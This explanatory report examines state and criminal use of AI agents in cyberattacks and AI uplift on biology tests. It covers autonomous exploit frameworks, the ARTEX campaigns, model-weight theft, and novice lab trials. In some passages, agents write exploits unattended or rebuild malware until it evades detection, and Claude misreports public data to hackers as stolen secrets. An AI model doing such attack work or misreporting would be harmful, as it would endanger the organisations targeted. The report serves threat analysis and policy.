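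This is good evidence that the hackers worked faster, because people would have needed much longer just to type the documents. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded, since we can't tell from the number of documents how many recipients opened one. Microsoft judged that people still directed all of these operations.

### Attacks that run unattended

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that this limit no longer applied, at least for one group of hackers. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes "agentic threat activity" in its title as having crossed "a significant threshold". The report's main example was a system the researchers named exploit_agent, which they found on a server its operators had left exposed to the internet.

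*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system used several agents to watch widely used software for updates. When a maker issued a fix, the agents compared the old and new code, identified the flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and used it against machines that did not yet have the update. No step needed human approval. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, along with data stolen from victims.

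Google did not name a group or a state. It described the operators as Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, including one on where to enter access keys. The language of the comments doesn't show who the programmer works for. The stolen data came largely from French websites in media, entertainment and education, which are not obvious priorities for an intelligence service. Google also did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

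Full automation seems to have arrived first in attacks where the choice of victim matters least. GTG-1002 needed people at several points and exploit_agent apparently needed none, but they were attempting different things. A system that looks for unpatched machines can move on whenever an attempt fails, because another victim will do, while a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get into that ministry.

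The report also covered an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, in which Google saw hackers use CAIRN, an open-source framework for running attacks with AI agents. Aerospace companies are traditional targets for espionage, so a state may well have been involved, but neither Otto nor Matthews reports who the hackers were or what they took. Google saw another framework of this kind, PentAGI, used against organisations across Asia.

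The findings on state groups were more modest. Google described one China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, also reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Of the changes since February, the Chinese group's project is the clearest sign that states were moving towards automation themselves.

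Google also counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause, given the flaws models can now find, but the count covers attackers of every kind, and one month is a short period. Much AI-written attack code is useless. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Hultquist told Newsweek that attackers were mostly still using known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

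### ARTEX and the official warnings

The tool behind most of the government warnings is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 to help organisations test their own defences. It uses AI agents to automate attacks and typically tries large numbers of exploits for known flaws. It contains no AI model, so users have to connect one. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), the FBI said attackers had been using it since at least August. The public code was taken down on 8 October, but the tool kept spreading. A search found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and about 90% of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers.

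Criminals and state-backed hackers began using ARTEX at about the same time. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group that began using it against financial organisations in October. On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups using it. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) identifies two of them, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, as backed by the Chinese state. Two others, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, are North Korean. US agencies believe that Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, so some ARTEX users were already very capable hackers. Microsoft found that the groups used ARTEX to speed up their existing reconnaissance, password attacks and exploitation of web applications.

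In late November, reports emerged of a break-in at an unclassified system that the CIA and other US spy agencies use to analyse public information. Officials said that classified systems were unaffected, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, and the attackers were not yet known. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials now suspected China. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were "quite confident" of this for the spy agencies' system, and that they and outside experts thought China-linked hackers had likely also used ARTEX on the FBI's National Crime Information Center. A third attack interrupted the online systems through which the Agriculture Department pays farmers.

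Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. It was unclear how much damage they did. The Chinese Embassy rejected the allegations, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*.

The use of ARTEX in all three attacks is, on its own, weak evidence of Chinese involvement, although the New York Post, as relayed by Inquisitr, treated it as a major sign. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, but the code was public for about three months, copies still circulate, and Microsoft has seen North Koreans and criminals using it. Officials may have better evidence that they have not published, and SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the Times research on a server that the hackers appeared to have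 rented.

If the officials are right, the risk of detection has deterred state hackers less than Hultquist expected in February. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said ARTEX users gain speed but lose stealth and depth. A group might accept that trade-off when first trying to break into many unclassified systems, then work more quietly once inside. How useful such a tool would be to a skilled agency is still unclear.

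The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), was broader than the reporting on China but much less specific about who was responsible. (A Trump administration order has agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"; see Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The warning drew on the FBI's own investigations and on reports from victims. The bureau said the campaigns had been going on since at least October and listed government and law enforcement among the targets. It named no state, group or victim and gave no number of incidents. CISA, which protects civilian government networks, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. According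 to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, all of these warnings describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further.

### What the reporters cannot see

Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's operation almost step by step because a model's developer can read what its customers ask for and what the model does in reply. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If the hackers had also used another company's model, or done the most delicate work by hand, Anthropic's records would not have included that activity.

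Incident responders such as Mandiant see the victim's network. They can establish that a break-in happened and what the intruders touched, but they usually have to infer that AI was involved. The FBI suggests looking for very fast decisions, failed requests that the attacker quickly modifies and retries, and immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX is easier to recognise because its traffic sometimes contains the word "artex". A careful user would remove the word, and the FBI warns that attackers may do so. Defenders are therefore likely to catch careless users first, so well-run intelligence services are probably under-represented among those caught.

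Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because no supplier can monitor their use on private hardware. The exploit_agent operators combined commercial models with ones they ran themselves, and researchers learned of this only through the exposed server. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked groups have also run AI in their victims' cloud accounts, which gives them free computing power and reduces outside monitoring.

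It is also getting harder to tell who is using an account with a commercial AI developer, because criminals steal access to paid AI services and resell it. This confusion occasionally helps the developer. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Among these requests, Anthropic found surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking. It considered the user who sent the footage likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, and that user presumably did not expect an American company to see it.

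Because of these gaps, the public record probably understates how much states use AI, and nobody outside the agencies can estimate by how much. The gaps are not evidence that the hidden operations are more advanced than the known ones. A repeat of GTG-1002 is unlikely to come to light in the same way, because a group could now download a model at least as capable as the one GTG-1002 used, and no AI company would have any record of the campaign. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 only after the 2025 campaign had ended.

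## How much does AI add for a state that already has skilled hackers?

AI saves a skilled state's hackers a lot of time, so the same people can attack more targets and exploit newly published flaws sooner. It helps less with other constraints, such as the risk of detection and the need for government approval. The overall gain is probably much smaller than the share of the work done by AI agents would suggest, but recent Chinese campaigns show that it can still be large.

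### What limits a state's operations

By 2022, more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. Smeets (2022) argues in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that such units need linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers as well as staff to find flaws, write tools and run operations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats skilled operators as the bottleneck, because most stages of an intrusion have needed one, and predicts far more attacks if AI can replace them. AI most directly reduces the need for these operators, since agents already survey networks, write exploits and collect passwords in real operations.

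AI can also give a state more software flaws to exploit, but capable states seldom lacked ways into networks. According to Smeets, Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded that the US government was probably withholding dozens of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws stay useful because repairs are slow. Makers of industrial control systems took 150 days on average to fix a flaw, and their customers took longer still to install the fix. Extra zero-days therefore matter most against the few targets that keep everything up to date.

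AI currently harms attackers most by making them less stealthy. Google's analysts wrote in November 2026 that the new attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier as the models improve. The hacker "JackPoterz" had already used agents to rebuild malware until security products stopped detecting it, so AI can help attackers avoid some kinds of detection.

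After an agency copies a ministry's mail, someone who knows the language and the subject has to read it. Language models are well suited to this work. It happens on the agency's own computers after the riskiest part of the operation, so a mistake won't alert the ministry, and an analyst can check important passages against the original. The model may still miss things or make them up, as Claude did when it presented public information to GTG-1002 as stolen secrets.

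Political approval is much harder to automate. When US Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet, legal experts helped specify whom to notify and how to authorise the operation. A model could draft the paperwork, but an official would still have to accept responsibility for the decision. Approval delays some governments more than others, and one that lets contractors choose targets may lose little time.

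Some operations also need people on site. Smeets recalls that a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and that the United States and Israel used this intelligence to update and install the Stuxnet virus.

### How many more operations could the same staff run?

Suppose a hacking unit has a fixed number of staff hours, and AI takes over a share *f* of the hours that each operation needs. People still supply the remaining 1 − *f*, so the same staff can run at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as many operations. The limit is five times as many if *f* is 80% and ten times as many if it is 90%. Taken literally, Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign would imply a gain in this range.

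The calculation is risky to take literally because the formula needs a share of staff hours, and Anthropic's percentage may partly count requests that no person would have bothered to send. Errors in *f* also matter more as *f* rises, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the limit.

Checking the agent's work lowers the limit further. If checking takes a share *r* of the original hours, the limit becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *r*). The table applies this to a unit that mounts ten operations a year and succeeds in eight. All the figures are invented, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

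| Situation | Operations a year | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 8 |
| AI does 90% of the work | 100 | 80 |
| Staff spend a tenth of the original hours checking it | 50 | 40 |
| Noisier attacks cut the success rate from 80% to 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Officials approve no more than 24 operations | 24 | 12 |

A tenfold gain has shrunk to 50%. But with only 24 operations to run, the staff would have more than half their time free, which they could use to work more stealthily or go after harder targets. In a unit that depends on approvals, AI may therefore improve the quality of operations more than it increases their number.

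The table also leaves out some of what hackers lose when they are caught. They generally have to abandon the servers and web addresses they used in a failed operation, and defenders who have seen a tool once can look for it elsewhere. An easily detected attack on an unimportant target could therefore expose a hidden operation that has been running for years.

The length of an operation matters as well as the staff hours it takes. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes an investigation by the security company Kaspersky into Chinese-speaking hackers who attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The hackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, it mapped the network in about five hours, and they had taken over administrators' accounts within three to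 four days. An agent that worked instantly would have shortened the operation only from about 18 days to 15, unless the hackers could also have skipped the two-week wait.

### Do criminals gain more than states?

In February 2026, John Hultquist of Google predicted that AI would on average help smaller criminal groups more than state hackers. States already have the skills, so AI helps them do faster what they could already do, while it gives a criminal who cannot write exploits a new ability. Criminals can also accept a higher risk of detection, because a gang that steals passwords may need only a few hours inside a network, while a spy may want to read a foreign ministry's mail for years. Google's own findings in September gave some support to the argument about skills, and the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*,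 sums them up.

States had also automated a good deal of their hacking before AI agents existed. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a platform that a Chinese contractor group used to scan for targets from many machines at once. The group had been operating since 2018 and worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024, so a state that only wanted to make more attempts had little need for a language model.

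Intrusions take more labour than attempts, and evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that AI can help even a state with skilled hackers carry them out. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that the company links to the Chinese state. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

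In Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says that hackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour over the 15 years CrowdStrike has tracked such activity, while with ARTEX the figure could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many commands, but it doesn't mean hackers can carry out 37 times as many operations. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens of input, and the operator still stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese.

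The campaign's success rate is uncertain. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed a break-in, or had moderate confidence of one, at about 70% of the targets (roughly 140 organisations). Zorz reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine. At many of the others, the hackers may have gained access but never used it, or not had time to use it before CrowdStrike looked. This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen the group use AI tools, and the group's list of targets grew at the same time. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison, which no one has for GTG-1002.

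Two cases from Taiwan also suggest gains in scale. According to Lee, the security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. If labour were the only limit, a doubling would mean AI did half the work, far short of the 80 to 90% claimed for GTG-1002. In the other case, an attacker used up to eight AI agents over four days in July to map 21 government systems, take over at least 85 accounts and steal more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream investigated the attack and called it nearly autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

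The exploit_agent system has already shown that AI can attack a flaw soon after the software's maker publishes a fix, without human help. States may gain more from this speed than criminals, because intelligence agencies have often prepared their targets in advance. Smeets writes that the most mature agencies have spent enormous sums on mapping foreign networks, and that Britain's GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by the engineers who run those networks. When a new flaw appears, such an agency can look up which of its targets run the affected software and attack them before they update. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, which will give agencies more chances to do this.

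AI also lets a state make fuller use of old stolen data. During the Vapor Panda campaign, an operator gave the agent a file taken from a Greek government body's mail server in 2022, along with material from a 2024 leak. The agent used them to read mailboxes and get into the internal network. Agencies that have been collecting data for decades must hold much that nobody has had time to go through.

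Hultquist may be right that criminals gain more relative to what they could do before. But a state can gain less in proportion and still do more additional harm, because it starts with better skills, prepared targets and more money for computing. His point about noise applies less well to the Chinese groups that use ARTEX, though agencies that depend on long, quiet access to a few targets may have chosen differently.

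### How states obtain strong models

The simplest route is to use a model from a developer in the state's own country. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails." Lee adds that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their products, so they are unlikely to make the kind of disclosure that revealed GTG-1002. This does not prove that DeepSeek cooperated with the hackers, because anyone can download its open-weight models.

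Such downloads give every state a minimum level of capability, only months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests. A government without an AI industry would mainly have to pay for hardware and for people to build a good harness. The routes below matter mainly to states that also want the most recent months of progress, or a model that its developer has withheld from the public.

Some governments can get AI models that are closed to the public. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said that they refuse less often when handling classified material. It listed intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their uses. The announcement does not show that agencies use the models to break into networks.

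Other states can buy or steal access. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. In one intrusion, the attacker set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account and then tried to obtain more of the specialised chips that run them. The rising prices suggest that demand has grown faster than supply, but we can't tell from them how many buyers work for governments. The developer also keeps control of a stolen account, which makes it a poor basis for a long secret programme.

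Distillation avoids that dependence. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which passes on some of the first model's skill without revealing its weights. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers* reports that Google saw more of these attempts in late 2025. In its February 2026 tracker, Google attributed them to private companies and researchers and had not seen state hackers attack the leading models directly. A state could still benefit if a company in its own country did the copying. Distillation works less well for hacking skills that the original model's safeguards withhold, because the copier can't collect those answers for training.

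Theft of the weights would give a state the complete model, outside its developer's control. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024):

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
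- Level 4 should stop routine operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations.
- Level 5 should stop the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND described a level 4 attacker as roughly 100 people with a year and $10 million, and an attacker at level 5, the highest, as roughly 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. A company could therefore be safe from criminal gangs and still lose its model weights to a determined government. RAND judged that reaching level 5 security would take years and probably need help from national security agencies.

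Investigators did not report that any of the state campaigns described above relied on stolen weights. As long as open models trail by only a few months, stealing weights is a very difficult operation that gains a state only a short lead. Theft becomes more attractive when a developer restricts access to a model that is far ahead, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A state's existing hackers also matter more for theft than for any of the other routes.

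### Codebreaking

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an internal model's findings on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The findings include a new attack on certain lattice problems, but the attack needs a powerful quantum computer, and such machines are still years from practical use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

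Two days later, the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC has said these discoveries are separate from the lattice work (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also backed a faster move (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

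Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA did not say in its guidance that AI had done so, but it told operators to remove several widely used methods that the government had never approved for their networks.

If AI produces a practical attack on encryption, states will gain far more from it than criminals will. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, and few criminals keep such archives. New encryption would protect later messages, but not those that an adversary has already copied. The NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, also learned of the discoveries before the public did, through the private disclosures.

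### What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and a repair can close a flaw to every attacker at once. The clearest example is Mozilla, which made 271 repairs credited to Mythos in one month. Software makers have the source code, don't need to hide, and can search a program before they release it. Some also got access to Mythos Preview months before the public could use a comparable model.

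*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI might change each. Defenders control the layout of their networks and can watch what happens on them, while an intruder has to get past every layer. But attackers choose when and whom to strike, and defenders have to keep their systems running while they make changes. Lohn found the field too varied for a single answer. AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

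The need to keep systems running matters most after a software maker publishes a fix. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to test and install updates, and attackers used to need 20 days to turn a fix into an exploit, leaving the organisation exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and the organisation would have to install the fix by day 11 to bring it back to ten. These figures are invented, but they show why software makers that get better at finding flaws can leave their slower customers worse off for a while, because attackers can use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs.

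Large technology companies can probably update that quickly, and they can afford staff and AI tools to watch for intruders. The title of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* refers to "trailing-edge organizations", which lag behind in their defences and may have little AI of their own to use against AI-assisted attackers. Outside help is also limited. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report that some organisations were turned away when they sought emergency help after a break-in.

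Up to 2028, AI probably favours attackers against organisations that are slow to update their software, but it may favour defenders who can continuously search and repair their own. In the longer run, software makers could remove many flaws before release, leaving fewer for attackers to find. No public data yet show how much damage AI has helped attackers do or helped defenders prevent.

Strong defenders cannot rely entirely on their own security in the meantime, because a state can reach them through weaker organisations they trust. Kapko reports that Microsoft attributed separate ARTEX activity, including an attack on ConnectWise customers, to another Chinese group, Storm-0940. Firms use ConnectWise's software to manage their clients' computers.

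## What do tests show about AI help with dangerous biology?

General-purpose AI models now answer hard written questions about virology better than most virologists, and they help novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. The evidence that they help novices succeed in a laboratory is much weaker. In a 2025 trial, novices with AI completed a core set of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled their chances of success, and the models it tested are now old.

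Biological design tools have to be assessed separately from chat models because they help in a different way. A chat model's explanations are most useful to someone who doesn't already know the methods. The user of a design tool must know what to ask for, which proposals to pick, and how to make and test them. These tools have helped scientists create working viruses that infect bacteria, but that is still far from creating a human pathogen.

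### Written questions

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer scores only if it selects every true one.

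Expert virologists averaged about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

The experts' score looks low mainly because an answer counts as correct only if it judges all five statements correctly. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). On the same assumptions, a score of 61% needs about 91% accuracy per statement.

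Current models score about 61% on the VCT. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives this figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same. SecureBio got a similar result on a revised version of the test, which makes answers harder to guess from the wording. Both figures exclude questions that the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows, not how much it would tell an ordinary customer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no step change in its biological abilities.

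A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help someone complete an experiment. In a written question, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and put them into words. They also have to carry out the advice by hand, often without knowing whether it was good. An experiment can take weeks and fail at any step.

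*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, meant to reflect everyday work more closely. Agents have to interpret raw experimental data, because charts in papers can leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day. People still did the physical work that produced the data. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the actual danger.

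### Novices at a computer

A model's knowledge helps novices only if they can get it out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some used several mid-2025 models and others used only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

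On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. Both scores with AI were higher than those of experts who had the internet but no AI. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%.

Participants did equally well with and without AI on a long virology task. Both groups had received the scientific paper that described the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, some of the gain on other tests came from finding information faster, which would matter less to a trained team that already knows the literature.

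The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, one model scored 49% alone. Novices sometimes failed to ask the right question or overruled a correct answer, so testing a model alone can overstate what an untrained user would achieve with it.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence about dangerous requests, because at least one of the tests, the VCT, contains no explicitly hazardous material and may have given the safeguards little to block.

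### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but staff taught them no laboratory skills apart from safety.

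The five tasks used harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be success at all three middle tasks, which together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

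Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, estimated from all five tasks | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
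| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 favours AI. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05.

The interval in the first row is wide because the trial had only nine successes. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the interval covers true success rates with AI from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' chances, but it is compatible with AI doubling those chances, leaving them unchanged or somewhat reducing them. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

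The researchers had planned for a much clearer result, choosing the sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups did far worse than predicted, mostly because assembling DNA and producing the virus proved so hard.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all participants. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that combines all five tasks, which produced the estimates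 in the last two rows of the table. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task, and its interval suggests that a gain of more than 2.6 times is unlikely.

The result for growing cells is somewhat uncertain evidence of a benefit. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes, which raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck.

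Success in this trial would not have shown that someone could make a weapon. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately so that nobody had to combine them into one project. They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst harm that the most capable models could do. The newest model in the trial, GPT-5, became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released several generations since.

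### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The effect may have been small because the novices lacked tacit knowledge that the models could not supply. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users.

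The models' mistakes may also explain the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA assembly task for SecureBio and RAND, using participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

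This makes the hands-on part look easier, since 12 successes out of 29 is 41%, whereas 12 out of 56 is 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. This seems reasonable for tasks where wrong advice was the obstacle, but as of November 2026 it was still a prediction.

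Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill people normally learn from a mentor. But only five of the 76 completed all three core tasks, in a laboratory that others had set up. Inexperience kept most of these novices from finishing in the eight weeks they had, and the trial doesn't show how many would have succeeded with more time.

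SecureBio helped develop the VCT and took part in both Zhang and colleagues' study and the reanalysis, so these sources are not fully independent of one another.

### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies also run private tests, often with safeguards removed, and compare the results with thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

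Anthropic treats its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1. This does not mean it has proved that they can help an amateur build a weapon. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. A company that can't rule out such help has reason to apply the safeguards anyway.

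Anthropic has so far not publicly placed any model at CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, however, the company called that conclusion "much less clear" than it had been for earlier models, and accepted that without safeguards the model could help well-resourced actors. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September and on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

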